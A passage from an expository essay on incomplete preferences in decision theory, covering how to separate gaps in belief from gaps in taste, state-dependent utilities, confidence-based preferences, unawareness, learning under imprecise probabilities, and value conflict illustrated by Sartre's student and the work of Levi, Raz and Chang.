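Her taste gap for a known 50 percent chance of $100 runs from $25 to $50. Unlike the belief gap, its width depends on the stakes. Her overall gap for the policy depends on both her beliefs and her tastes, as these sure equivalents show:

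| Probability of relapse | Utility √x | Utility x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $9 | $30 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $50 |

The overall gap runs from $9 to $50, a width of $41, and there is no single way to divide it between beliefs and tastes. If we fix her attitude to risk at √x, the gap shrinks to $16 (from $9 to $25), which suggests that tastes account for the other $25. If we fix it at x, the gap shrinks to $20, which leaves $21 for tastes. The effect of the same uncertainty about the probability depends on how cautious she is. Karni and Vierø make the general point that the two kinds of incompleteness interact, so the measure of overall incompleteness is not the sum of the measures for beliefs and tastes.

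Tastes matter less when less money is at stake. Suppose the policy still pays $100 after a relapse but also pays something if she stays well:

| Payment if she stays well | Overall gap | Width divided by the amount at stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9.00 to $50.00 | 0.41 |
| $64 | $73.96 to $82.00 | 0.22 |
| $96 | $97.19 to $98.00 | 0.20 |

As the difference between the two payments shrinks, the final column approaches the belief gap of 0.2. Over a small enough range of money, any smooth utility function is almost a straight line, so the patient's indecision about risk hardly affects her choice. Karni and Vierø prove this in general, and show that for small stakes the taste gap is roughly proportional to the variance of the lottery. In principle, an experimenter could therefore isolate beliefs by making the stakes tiny, but people may not think carefully about a choice worth a few cents. Karni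 and Vierø also design payment schemes that give people an incentive to reveal each range truthfully.

We can use these measures to compare people, though not always. Someone whose probability for an event ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 has more incomplete beliefs about it than someone whose probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, because the first person is undecided about every comparison that leaves the second undecided. Someone with a range from 0.6 to 0.7 has a narrower gap than either of them, but she is undecided about different comparisons. So if we define "more incomplete than" by which comparisons leave a person undecided, the relation is itself incomplete. Karni and Vierø complete it by using the widths of the ranges.

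Applying the measures to a simple investment problem provides another way to tell beliefs from tastes. An investor holds equal amounts of two securities. One pays a dollar if an event occurs, and the other pays a dollar if it does not, so she has no risk. She can exchange one for the other at a price. If her utility functions are smooth and concave (she is risk-averse), her view of a very small trade depends only on the odds, not on her attitude to risk, because an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both states.

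If her probability for the event ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, her odds range from 3/7 to 1. At any price between those odds, she would buy the first security on some of her probabilities and sell it on others, so she may keep her riskless holding. An investor who is certain that the probability is 0.4 has a reason to trade at every price except 2/3. A gap in her tastes for risk leaves open only how much she will trade. So keeping a riskless position over a wide range of prices is better evidence of a gap in beliefs than reluctance to give up a position that already carries risk.

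### When utilities depend on the state

So far we have assumed that money is worth the same to the patient whether or not she relapses. But she might be more cautious when ill, or have more or less use for money. If so, the comparisons that separate beliefs from tastes can give the wrong answer.

Suppose she is certain that her utility for x dollars is 10√x if she relapses and x if she does not. A known 50 percent chance of $100 then has a utility of 50 in both states, while $40 has a utility of about 63 if she relapses and 40 if she does not. If the probability of a relapse is 0.3, the average utility of $40 is about 47, so the 50 percent chance of $100 is better. If the probability is 0.5, the average is about 52, so the $40 is better. Her incomplete beliefs allow both probabilities, so she cannot rank the two options. This looks like a gap in tastes because the options themselves have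 known probabilities, but only her beliefs are incomplete.

We can detect this error by asking what she would choose if she knew she would relapse and if she knew she would not. She would take the cash in one case and the chance in the other. This violates Anscombe and Aumann's state-independence axiom, which requires an agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state.

When preferences are complete, the axiom guarantees that a single probability distribution and a single utility function represent them. It does much less when preferences have gaps, because it can only carry over preferences that the agent has. Nau proves that it still guarantees at least one matching pair of a probability distribution and a state-independent utility function. But the full set that represents her preferences may also need functions that cannot be split into a probability distribution and a state-independent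 utility function.

Nau illustrates the problem with an act X that yields the worst prize in state 1, a middling prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. Give the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the first two states, and u₁ and u₂ the utilities of the middling prize in those states. The agent's preferences imply that each state has a probability of at least 0.1, that the value of X is at least 0.5, and that

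- V(X) − 0.5 ≥ p₁ × (0.9 − u₁)
- V(X) − 0.5 ≥ p₂ × (u₂ − 0.1).

If the middling prize has the same utility in both states, that utility is below 0.9 or above 0.1, so at least one of the right-hand sides is positive. X must then be worth more than 0.5, and Nau calculates that its lowest possible value is about 0.564. But the ordinary axiom allows the prize to be worth 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, in which case both right-hand sides are zero and X could be worth exactly 0.5. The axiom allows this because the agent's preferences are mostly about complicated acts, so there are few direct comparisons between prizes for it to carry from one state to another.

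Nau therefore strengthens the axiom so that it also applies when a comparison between prizes is only one part of a larger comparison. The agent can move that part to another event if she reduces its weight enough to allow for her uncertainty about how likely the two events are. With this stronger axiom, pairs of a prior and a state-independent utility function are enough to represent her preferences.

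Teddy Seidenfeld suggested another solution. In the example, the axioms prevent the agent from preferring a 54 percent chance of the best prize to X, so he would infer that she prefers X to that chance. This would follow logically if her preferences were complete. Nau accepts that the inference could be a useful additional axiom but doubts that rationality requires it, since the purpose of dropping completeness was to let an agent have no preference either way. This seems right, because inferring a preference from the absence of its opposite assumes completeness for that pair.

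When there are finitely many prizes, including a best and a worst, a simpler condition, together with independence and continuity, also guarantees a representation by pairs. Suppose that, for each lottery an act f might yield, the agent finds getting that lottery in every state at least as good as the act g. Then she must rank f at least as high as g.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, had already obtained a set of pairs whose utilities are "almost state-independent". The word "almost" is needed because the average of two expected utility functions that differ in both beliefs and tastes may not be interpretable as an ordinary expected utility function. In the last section, by contrast, the average of two utility functions was itself an ordinary utility function, and adding it to the set changed nothing.

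Nau retells an example by Seidenfeld and colleagues with two pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. In one pair, state 1 has a probability of 0.1 and a middling prize has a utility of 0.1. In the other, these numbers are 0.3 and 0.4. If we multiply probability by utility for each prize in each state and average the results across the two pairs, state 1 has a probability of 0.2, and the middling prize has a utility of 0.325 in state 1 and about 0.231 in state 2. The prize's utility now depends on the state, although it didn't in either of the original pairs.

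Now suppose the agent strictly prefers the middling prize to a 10 percent chance of the best prize, and strictly prefers a 40 percent chance of the best prize to the middling prize. This excludes both original pairs, because each treats one of these comparisons as a tie. The averages between them remain, but none has a state-independent utility. Some are as close as we like to one of the original pairs, which is what "almost" means here. Nau regards the example as fragile, because if the agent tightens either limit by any definite amount, the axioms eliminate everything except one of the two original pairs, and if she tightens both, her preferences become incoherent.

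*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) concludes from work of this kind that extending Anscombe and Aumann's axioms to incomplete preferences has limits and may reduce clarity.

### What choices cannot reveal

These axioms can require the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state, but even the strongest of them cannot determine whether the prizes matter equally to her in every state.

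Suppose the patient is willing to exchange a dollar payable only if she relapses for a dollar payable only if she does not. The obvious explanation is that she thinks the two states are equally likely. But she might think that a relapse is twice as likely and that money would be half as useful to her after one:

| | Probability | Utility scale | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse, equal scales | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
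| No relapse, equal scales | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Relapse, unequal scales | 2/3 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| No relapse, unequal scales | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

An act's value depends only on the products of probability and utility, so every act has the same value under both explanations, and no choice between acts could show which explanation is correct. The state-independence axiom does not help, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number leaves her ranking within that state unchanged. Economists usually get a unique probability by assuming that utility has the same scale in every state, but Nau calls the attribution of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable".

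The problem is worse when the agent has gaps, because it affects what kind of gap she has as well as the size of her probabilities. Suppose the patient is certain that the probability of a relapse is 0.4, but has not settled how much money would matter to her if she were ill again. She thinks a dollar could be worth anything from about 0.64 to 1.5 times as much after a relapse as it would be otherwise. If that ratio is k, relapse carries the following share of the total weight:

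0.4k / (0.4k + 0.6).

This share is 0.3 at the bottom of her range and 0.5 at the top. She therefore makes the same comparisons as the patient whose probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and who values money equally in both states. For example, she cannot rank the policy against a known 45 percent chance of $100. Her belief gap is 0.2 by Karni and Vierø's measure, even though her beliefs are complete and she is undecided only about what money is worth to her.

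The opposite error is also possible. A patient might be undecided between the two explanations in the table, and so be unable to say whether the probability of a relapse is 1/2 or 2/3. Since each act has the same value under both explanations, her uncertainty would never produce a gap in her preferences.

How serious this problem is depends on the event. In a small bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, we can reasonably assume that money is worth the same whatever the colour, so comparing the bet with known chances measures beliefs. But a relapse could change what the patient needs, what she enjoys and how long she expects to live. We would then need evidence other than her choices between acts, such as her own estimate of the probability, to separate her beliefs from her tastes.

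## When does ignorance leave a preference incomplete?

Ignorance can cause a gap in beliefs or tastes, but it does not always. Someone who does not know whether it will rain can still prefer to take an umbrella.

### Four things an agent may not know

When she chooses between treatments A and B, the patient might be ignorant of any of the following:

- Facts: whether treatment A will really give her 20 more years.
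- Probabilities: how likely it is to do so.
- Her own tastes: how much she would mind living at 70 percent quality.
- What is truly valuable: whether a longer life at 70 percent is better for her than a shorter one at 90 percent, even if she knows exactly how much she would mind it.

Expected utility theory deals with unknown facts by averaging over the possibilities, provided the agent can say how likely each one is. Economists have treated unknown tastes in much the same way. In David Kreps's 1979 model, an agent chooses a menu now and an option from it later. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) explains that she ranks menus as if she were maximising the utility of what she will later consume, with a utility function that depends on the state. The states stand for the tastes she might turn out to have, so she can rank every menu without knowing what she will want.

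### Averaging over an unknown weight

Suppose the patient's true weight on length is either 0.35 or 0.55, and she gives each a probability of one half.

| | Weight 0.35 | Weight 0.55 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.805 | 0.865 | 0.835 |
| Choose B | 0.8475 | 0.8175 | 0.8325 |
| Learn the weight, then choose | 0.8475 | 0.865 | 0.85625 |

She prefers A by 0.0025, just as she would if she knew that her weight was 0.45. If she thought the higher weight slightly less likely, with a probability of about 0.47, she would be indifferent, and one more day of life under either treatment would make her prefer that treatment. Her preference is therefore complete even though she doesn't know her weight.

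She would still benefit from learning her weight before choosing. She would then take B in one case and A in the other, which raises her expected score by 0.02125. An extra year of life adds 0.0225 on average, so she would give up about eleven months of life to find out. In Kreps's setting, she gains the same amount by keeping both treatments on the menu until she learns her tastes. A patient can therefore truthfully say that she does not know which treatment is better for her, and be willing to give up a lot to find out, while having a complete preference.

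### Unsettled probabilities

The calculation needs a probability for each weight. If the patient can say only that the probability of the higher weight is between 0.2 and 0.6, her expected weight lies between 0.39 and 0.47. B is better at the bottom of this range and A at the top. Adding a year to A does not make it better than B across the whole range, because A+ beats B only at weights above 0.40. If she prefers one option to another only when it is better at every probability she considers possible, as in Bewley's model, she has a gap.

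Unsettled probabilities do not always leave a preference incomplete. If the patient's range were 0.5 to 0.9, she would prefer A at every probability in it. Completeness also depends on the decision rule. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts Bewley's rule with one that Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied in 2011, under which an agent ranks one option at least as high as another if at least one of her probability distributions supports that ranking. The patient whose range is 0.2 to 0.6 would then rank A and B each at least as high as the other, so her preferences would formally be complete. But they would not be transitive, since she would be indifferent between A and B and between B and A+ while preferring A+ to A.

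Apart from exact ties, these two rules give her the same strict preferences and differ only in whether they call the remaining cases gaps or indifference. An extra year does not make her prefer A to B, so by the small-improvement test, "gap" is the better description.

Nakamura and Yanagita also describe a rule that averages the two kinds of comparison. A scores 0.0245 less than B at worst and 0.0115 more at best, so the average favors B and the patient would prefer it. This rule ranks every pair, but it guarantees only a weaker form of transitivity, which covers chains that begin and end with options whose value does not depend on the state.

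### Utilities without a common scale

Even with exact probabilities, the patient can average her two utility functions only if a score means the same thing on both. The scoring rule gives 20 years in perfect health a score of 1 at either weight. She could instead assume that an extra year of life has the same value at either weight, or that an extra percentage point of health does. With a probability of one half for each weight, the results are:

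| What has the same value at both weights | Average acts like a weight of | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years in perfect health | 0.450 | A |
| An extra year of life | 0.428 | B |
| An extra percentage point of health | 0.468 | A |

If she has no reason to favour one of these scales, her preference between A and B has a fairly narrow gap. She would prefer B on every scale if A offered less than about 19.5 years, and A on every scale if it offered more than about 20.4. The gap is therefore about ten months wide, compared with about four years when she used no probabilities. But if nothing limits how she may scale the two functions, their average can have the same effect as any weight between 0.35 and 0.55. The gap is then about four years again, so knowing the probabilities does not narrow it.

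A person who is unsure of the facts can still compare the outcomes, because a single utility function covers them all. If she is unsure of her tastes, she may still be able to compare them if her own feelings provide a common measure. Comparison seems hardest when she is unsure what is truly valuable, since a theory that puts length of life first and one that puts health first need not share any unit.

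### Confidence and stakes

An agent may also have an exact estimate but refuse to rely on it because the evidence is weak. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) develops this idea into a theory on which an agent lacks a preference exactly when she has too little confidence, given the stakes, in the beliefs she would need to form it.

Hill describes an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone has watched fifteen draws with replacement, nine of them black, and can bet on the next draw. A small bet wins $15 if the ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, and a large bet wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. If her utility is proportional to money, either bet is worth taking when the probability of black is above 0.4, so the usual independence axiom requires her to treat them alike. Hill thinks she could reasonably prefer the small bet to not betting, yet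 have no preference between the large bet and not betting. If only 40 percent of the balls were black, nine or more black draws would occur about 9.5 percent of the time, so the evidence passes a statistical test at the 10 percent level. But she might want a stricter test before risking a million dollars.

Hill represents confidence by a family of nested sets of probability distributions. The agent is more confident of a belief if it holds throughout a larger set. A function D assigns one of these sets to each pair of acts, and never assigns a smaller set when the stakes are higher. With V for expected utility, as before:

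f ≽ g exactly when V(f; π, u) ≥ V(g; π, u) for every π in D(f, g).

In Bewley's model, D assigns the same set of probabilities to every pair of options. Here the set can differ between pairs. Suppose the agent uses probabilities of black from 0.5 to 0.7 for the small bet and from 0.35 to 0.85 for the large one. The small bet's expected value is between $2.50 and $7.50, so she takes it. The large bet's expected value ranges from minus $125,000 to $1,125,000, so she neither prefers one of taking and refusing it to the other nor is indifferent between them.

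The agent's best estimate could stay at exactly 0.6. The gap in her preferences then comes from the standard of evidence she applies to large bets, and Hill classes that standard as a taste. Two people can be equally confident in the same beliefs and have different gaps because one demands more confidence before acting. On this theory, either more evidence or a greater willingness to act on limited confidence would close the gap.

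Hill weakens independence and transitivity so that they still determine the direction of any preference the agent has, but do not always require her to have one. As a result, she might prefer a bet of $30 against $20 to one of $15 against $10, and so on through 100,000 small increases, yet not prefer the final, million-dollar bet to no bet. If she accepted each increase in turn, she would end up with a bet she would not have chosen at the start. Whether she would accept them all depends on how she measures the stakes, which Hill leaves open. If the stakes are the largest difference between the two options' results, each increase is a small decision. If they are the worst result either option could produce, the stakes rise at every step, and at some point she no longer prefers the next increase.

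Hill distinguishes two ways an agent can choose when her preferences are incomplete and she cannot put off the decision. She can use only the beliefs she is confident enough in, as a doctor might, or follow a hunch, as an entrepreneur might. A cautious bettor who uses only those beliefs would judge the large bet by its lowest value and refuse it. A bettor who follows a hunch that the probability is 0.6 would value the bet at $500,000 and accept it.

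The cautious method can produce cycles, because the agent may judge the same act by different standards in different comparisons. In one of Hill's examples, an act that yields 1,000 or nothing is worth 400 when the alternative could lose 2,000, but 600 when the alternative is a sure 500. The agent prefers the sure 500 to the act that could lose 2,000, that act to the one that yields 1,000 or nothing, and the one that yields 1,000 or nothing to the sure 500. Hill proves that to guarantee transitive choices while respecting her confidence, the agent must in effect set the standard for each act separately.

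### Consequences that no one has imagined

So far the patient has been able to list the possible outcomes. But she may know that a new medicine could have a side effect nobody has thought of. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give the example of two medications, each of which can succeed, fail or have some consequence that is "none of the above". The agent can fully describe only four of the nine possible combinations.

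Their agent still has complete preferences. She assigns a probability to discovering something unforeseen and a utility to whatever it is. This "utility of the unknown" is higher if the prospect excites her and lower if it frightens her.

Suppose an old drug succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise fails. A new one succeeds 76 percent of the time, fails 19 percent of the time and has an unforeseen consequence in the remaining 5 percent. If success has a utility of 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen consequence u, the old drug has an expected utility of 0.7 and the new one 0.76 + 0.05u, so the new drug is better only if u is above −1.2. An agent who settles on a value of u can compare the drugs, but one who can say only that u is between −3 and 0 cannot, so their preference is incomplete.

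Edi Karni's more recent *Awareness of Unawareness Begets Indecisiveness* drops the assumption that the agent can assess the unknown. The agent cannot compare some acts that pay different sums of money in different states, because those states may include consequences whose effect on her welfare she cannot judge. Even two insurance policies with clear payouts could be hard to rank, since the value of the money may depend on what else has happened to her. She might then appear unsure of the probabilities, like the patient who has not settled what money would be worth to her after a relapse.

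Which model is better depends on what the utility of the unknown is meant to measure. It could measure an agent's fear or excitement, which are real attitudes that she may be content to act on. But if she wants it to measure how good or bad the consequence would actually be for her, she has almost nothing to base it on.

### Can information close the gap?

If ignorance is the source of a gap in an agent's preferences, she could learn something that would close it without changing the options or what she cares about. The patient would prefer B if she learnt that her weight was 0.35, and A if she learnt that it was 0.55. A patient who already knows all the facts and is torn between her values has nothing of this kind to learn. The options must stay the same because news that B now offers 22 years would end a patient's indecision whatever its source.

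The patient may not need to learn the exact weight to form a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard way to learn with a set of probability distributions, which is to update each one separately. Suppose the patient who puts the probability of the higher weight between 0.2 and 0.6 can spend a month on a drug that temporarily lowers her quality of life to 70 percent. She has an 80 percent chance of coping well if her weight on length is 0.55, and a 20 percent chance if it is 0.35. If she copes well, her range becomes 0.50 to 0.86 and she prefers A. If she copes badly, it becomes 0.06 to 0.27 and she prefers B. She can predict that she will have a preference after the month without knowing which treatment she will prefer.

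But if her range had included every probability between 0 and 1, it would still include them all after the month, whatever happened. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses it as a problem for the view that an agent's range should include every distribution compatible with her evidence. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) replies that a large class of imprecise beliefs does not have this problem.

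In models by Massimo Marinacci and by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, an agent who keeps observing the same urn eventually learns the truth. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* instead lets uncertainty about the probabilities persist, to account for experimental subjects who kept violating a standard axiom. *Familiarity breeds completeness* (Karni 2014) studies agents who cannot compare acts that depend on different sources of uncertainty, and defines what it means for a source to become more familiar.

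Sometimes an agent can get the information only by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) reports simulations that the AI model Claude Fable 5 designed and wrote. One involved ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth zero. An agent that chose the safe option whenever no project was clearly better never tried a project in 300 runs, so it learnt nothing and its preferences stayed incomplete. Another agent started with the same beliefs but picked at random among the options that no other option clearly beat. All eleven options qualified at first, but only one did by the end. This agent did about as well as one with exact probabilities. In a separate simulation without feedback, acting on a definite guess was no better than flipping a coin.

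The essay responds to Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that we are unaware of so many of our acts' long-run effects that we cannot rank the acts by their consequences for everyone. It argues that an agent can still prefer a policy of exploring. In its example, a familiar activity yields 1 per period. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per period if it is favourable and causes a harm of 50 on the first try if it is not, so one try reveals which it is. Over 500 periods, trying the unfamiliar activity is better if the probability that it is favourable exceeds 0.09, so an agent whose probabilities for that outcome run from 0.15 to 0.9 prefers to try it.

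DiGiovanni answered that we do not know how much time we have, and that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all the ones that could reverse the verdict. The example supports the point about time, because over 250 periods the threshold is 0.17, which is inside the agent's range. An agent who does not know whether she has 250 periods or 500 therefore has a preference gap about whether to explore at all.

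Some ignorance may be permanent. The patient can live with only one of the treatments, and she cannot learn from a month's trial how she will feel after ten years. Discoveries can also make people feel more ignorant. Karni and Vierø contrast the exploration of the Earth, which left fewer regions to explore, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which raised new questions. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* models an agent who does not expect to know her preferences even when she has to choose, and who dislikes choosing between options she cannot rank with certainty. Unlike Kreps's agent, she may prefer a shorter menu.

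Ignorance still counts as the source of an incomplete preference when it is permanent, because the missing information would complete the preference if the agent had it. But nobody can then test whether it would, and her choices may look the same as those of someone whose values conflict. This problem is greatest for ignorance of what is truly valuable, since people disagree about what would count as evidence and about whether there is a fact to discover. The same problem makes it hard to refute the philosophers who regard vagueness itself as a kind of ignorance.

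## How do clashing values leave a preference incomplete?

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) recalls that one of his students asked him for advice during the German occupation of France. The student could travel to England and join the Free French forces, or stay at home with his mother. His brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he longed to avenge him. But his mother was at odds with his father, who leaned towards collaboration, and her remaining son was all she lived for.

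### What the student could not find out

Ignorance was part of his problem. He knew that he could help his mother, but he might get stuck in Spain on the way to England, or arrive and spend the war filling in forms. Suppose he learns exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. He still has to weigh one against the other, and he cannot work out how to do that from these facts alone.

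Sartre considers other places the student might look for guidance. Christian doctrine requires him to love his neighbour, but doesn't specify whether that means his mother or his compatriots. Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as means, and he risks doing that to someone whichever he chooses. He could ask a priest, but some priests supported the resistance and others collaborated, so by choosing a priest he would more or less be choosing the advice. The student proposed to follow his stronger feeling. Sartre objects that the student could not measure his love for his mother in advance, because only staying would prove that he loved her enough to stay. Sartre advised him, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

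If the student's love already had a definite strength that he had not discovered, he would be ignorant of his own tastes, like the patient who does not know how much weight she gives to length of life. Sartre denies that there is anything to discover yet. This seems too strong, since the student could learn something from what he had already given up for his mother. But that evidence might well not settle a choice as close as this one.

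The student might also be ignorant of what is truly valuable. Andersson and Herlitz treat his case like that of music and sculpture, since no expert could tell him whether patriotic duties are more important than duties to a parent. Someone who thinks that one of them really is more important can agree that nobody knows which. Elson (2022) mentions in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that the philosopher Donald Regan has defended such a view. The student's preference would therefore clearly stay incomplete even if he knew all the facts about the war and his family, but it is an example of conflict only if there is no hidden truth about which duty is more important.

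### Why several values are not enough

Before the war, the student could be both a loyal son and a loyal citizen. Levi (1986), in *Conflict and Inquiry*, quotes John Dewey's remark that diversity "does not of itself imply conflict", although it makes conflict possible. Commitments that have been compatible for years can conflict when circumstances change.

An agent may have a complete preference even when values favour different options. A patient who gives length of life a weight of exactly 0.45 cares about both length and quality, and she can rank every treatment. Ranking options does not require a common unit of value either. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that a lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being than an apple pie does, although no unit measures what both add.

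At the opposite extreme, a patient has no way to weigh her values and prefers one treatment to another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. This amounts to accepting every weight from 0 to 1. She leaves many pairs of treatments unranked, and more as the number of values grows. If n values rank options independently and without ties, the chance that they all agree about a random pair is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is one half for two values, one in 16 for five and one in 512 for ten.

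To see what lies between these extremes, take the five treatments from the earlier table: A (20 years at 70 percent quality of life), A+ (21 years at 70 percent), B (15 years at 90 percent), C (18 years at 85 percent) and D (17 years at 79 percent). They form ten pairs. We can also ask how many years at 70 percent would be as good as B. With a weight of w on length, the answer is

11 + 4/w years.

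| Weights on length that she accepts | Pairs she can rank | Years at 70% that leave a gap with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 of 10 | Any number above 15 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 2 of 10 | 15.4 to 51 |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 5 of 10 | 18.3 to 22.4 |
| 0.44 to 0.45 | 9 of 10 | 19.9 to 20.1 |
| 0.45 only | 10 of 10 | None |

The patient who accepts every weight would not prefer a thousand years at 70 percent to 15 years at 90 percent. Excluding only the most extreme weights still leaves a gap of more than 35 years. We would expect a real patient's gap to be closer to a few years, which requires a fairly narrow range of weights.

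A range like this means that she has already ruled out many weights. She has rejected every weight below 1/3 if she is sure that 23 years at 70 percent would be better than B, and every weight above 4/7 if she is sure that B is better than 18 years at 70 percent. The student could probably make similar judgements. He might go without hesitation if his mother would barely miss him, or stay if the army could offer him only a desk job. Someone with "no settled way" to weigh two values can therefore still have some idea how they compare.

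There is some evidence that people's weights vary within a range. Cailloux and Destercke report that people in the beach clean-up experiment described earlier gave pollution, the more prominent consideration, more weight when choosing directly than when supplying a missing figure, as the experiment's researchers had predicted. A range that covers both weights might describe these people better than either weight alone, unless one of the procedures distorted their answers.

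### Choosing before the conflict is resolved

The student may have to decide before he has finished thinking. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* summarises the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between two kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative if the agent has not yet definitively compared the options, and assertive if she explicitly denies that they are comparable.

Tentative incompleteness can have any source. One patient may be waiting for a test result, while another has all her results but has not yet thought about whether she cares more about her grandchildren or her walks in the hills. Assertive incompleteness is harder to combine with ignorance, because someone who thinks she just doesn't know the right ranking would not deny that there is one. But a person can be wrong to deny it, as the student would be if he declared his two duties incomparable and later found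 that he could compare them.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, notes that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. They can still avoid choosing badly by picking a maximal option. Sen explains in *Reason and Justice* that an option is maximal if no alternative is better, and optimal only if it is at least as good as every alternative. When two options are unranked, both are maximal and neither is optimal, so a person who insisted on an optimal choice could not choose.

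Isaac Levi developed a stricter rule. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argues that people often have to act without having balanced their values, and that a rational act need only be "admissible". His theory starts from value commitments, such as moral principles, loyalties and personal projects. Each commitment rules out some ways of evaluating the options, but rarely leaves only one. The chapter *Value Structures* gives the example of Jones, who has borrowed money from Smith. Jones's commitment to paying his debts requires him to rank both cash and a cheque above not paying, but leaves open how he ranks cash against a cheque.

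When commitments clash, the agent suspends judgement and treats several utility functions as permissible. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues that if two functions are permissible, so is every weighted average of them. An average preserves all the rankings on which the two agree, and Levi thinks an open-minded agent should not exclude it. An option is admissible, or "E-admissible" in Levi's terms, if it ranks first on at least one permissible function.

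Adding the averages to the patient's set changes none of her preferences, but it does affect what she may choose. Suppose she can have A, B or a new treatment that offers 18 years at 80 percent. The new treatment comes second at both ends of her range, with scores of 0.835 and 0.855. But at a weight of 0.444 it scores 0.844, while A and B both score 0.833, so it is admissible.

If D replaces it, D is maximal but not admissible. As we saw earlier, D does not rank first at any weight in her range, because at both ends it is much closer to the worst option than to the best. If D and A were the only options, she could choose either. Levi accepts that what is permissible depends in this way on which options are available. He regards maximality as too weak a standard, and D illustrates why, since one of the other two treatments would have been better whichever weight in her range she settled on.

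Levi holds that value judgements are neither true nor false, so the permissible functions are not guesses about the patient's true utility function. His argument begins with probabilities. If an agent could be unsure which of two probability judgements was true, she could give each a probability and average the two into a third, definite judgement, so she would no longer be in suspense. Similarly, the patient who gave the weights 0.35 and 0.55 a probability of one half each ended up preferring A. The argument is less convincing for utilities, since they can be averaged only on a common scale, and she may not have one. But it does show how conflict differs from ignorance. A patient who is ignorant of her weight thinks that one of the weights is hers and the others are mistakes, whereas a patient whose values conflict does not think any of them is.

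Levi allows that conflicts can be resolved. *Moral Struggle*, the book's first chapter, describes our knowledge of good and evil as fragmentary, like science, and open to improvement through inquiry. Following Dewey, Levi holds that such inquiry ends a conflict by revising the agent's commitments, whereas information can end ignorance without changing them.

### Too few reasons or too many

Jones has no preference between cash and a cheque because his commitment gives him no reason to favour either, whereas the student has no preference because there are strong reasons on both sides. An ordinary preference relation records only that neither of them has a preference. In *Extended Preference Structures in MultiCriteria Decision Aid*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke propose a logic that distinguishes the two cases.

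They take the statement "x is at least as good as y" and ask separately whether there are enough reasons for it and whether there are enough reasons against it:

| Enough reasons for? | Enough reasons against? | Status of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | Unknown |
| Yes | Yes | Contradictory |

To compare two options, we need the status of this statement and of its converse, "y is at least as good as x". Each has four possible statuses, which gives 16 combinations, or ten if we count mirror images once. For Jones, both statements are unknown. For the student, both are contradictory. His brother's death is a reason to say that going is at least as good as staying, his mother's despair is a reason to deny it, and the same considerations bear on the converse. If we accept a statement only when it is true in this sense, we accept neither statement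 in either case, so both pairs count as incomparable. Tsoukiàs and Vincke reserve the word "incomparability" for pairs in which both statements are false.

In one example, five examiners each partly rank five candidates. One candidate counts as at least as good as another if at least three examiners agree and no more than one ranks the other strictly higher. This rule leaves eight of the ten pairs incomparable. For one of these pairs, the rankings contain too little information, while for another the examiners strongly disagree. Someone who has to appoint a candidate would want to know whether a pair is incomparable because of missing information or disagreement. Replacing "true" and "false" with degrees of credibility would not help, since low credibility can mean either that there is strong evidence against a statement or that there is no evidence at all.

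Having too few reasons overlaps only partly with ignorance, as having too many does with conflict. Jones lacks reasons without being ignorant of anything. A patient who reads two good clinical trials with opposite results has strong reasons on both sides, but she is ignorant of a fact. The logic describes the balance of reasons, whatever they are about. It also suggests that the small-improvement test is likely to miss gaps like Jones's, since a small discount for cash might be enough to decide Jones when nothing counts against it. The student's gap would remain after many small improvements.

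### Incomparability and parity

Joseph Raz thinks that some options are incommensurable, meaning that it is definitely false that either is better, definitely false that they are equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Elson explains how Raz builds a view of human agency on this. On Raz's "classical conception", reasons only eliminate the worse options, and the will chooses among the rest. He rejects the view that people normally do whatever they believe the strongest reasons support. He argues that hardly anything except desires could settle most choices among the options that are left, and that desires are not reasons.

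A person's preferences can be complete even when her reasons do not rank the options. In an example of Raz's that Chang discusses, a pear and a banana are incomparable, but someone who wants the pear can rationally choose it. Raz also suggests that having to choose makes people realise, or think they realise, that they want one option more. If that were generally true, few preference gaps would last until the moment of choice. Elson replies that he often picks something without coming to want it more, and can see afterwards that the other choice would also have been consistent with what he wanted.

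Chang agrees with Raz that in hard choices neither option is better and the two are not equally good, but she denies that they are incomparable. She also denies that ignorance or vagueness explains these cases, though vagueness is a separate dispute. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how things taste to you now, so you don't seem to be missing any information. Where you lack that authority, she argues that you can still be certain enough to act, just as you can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check.

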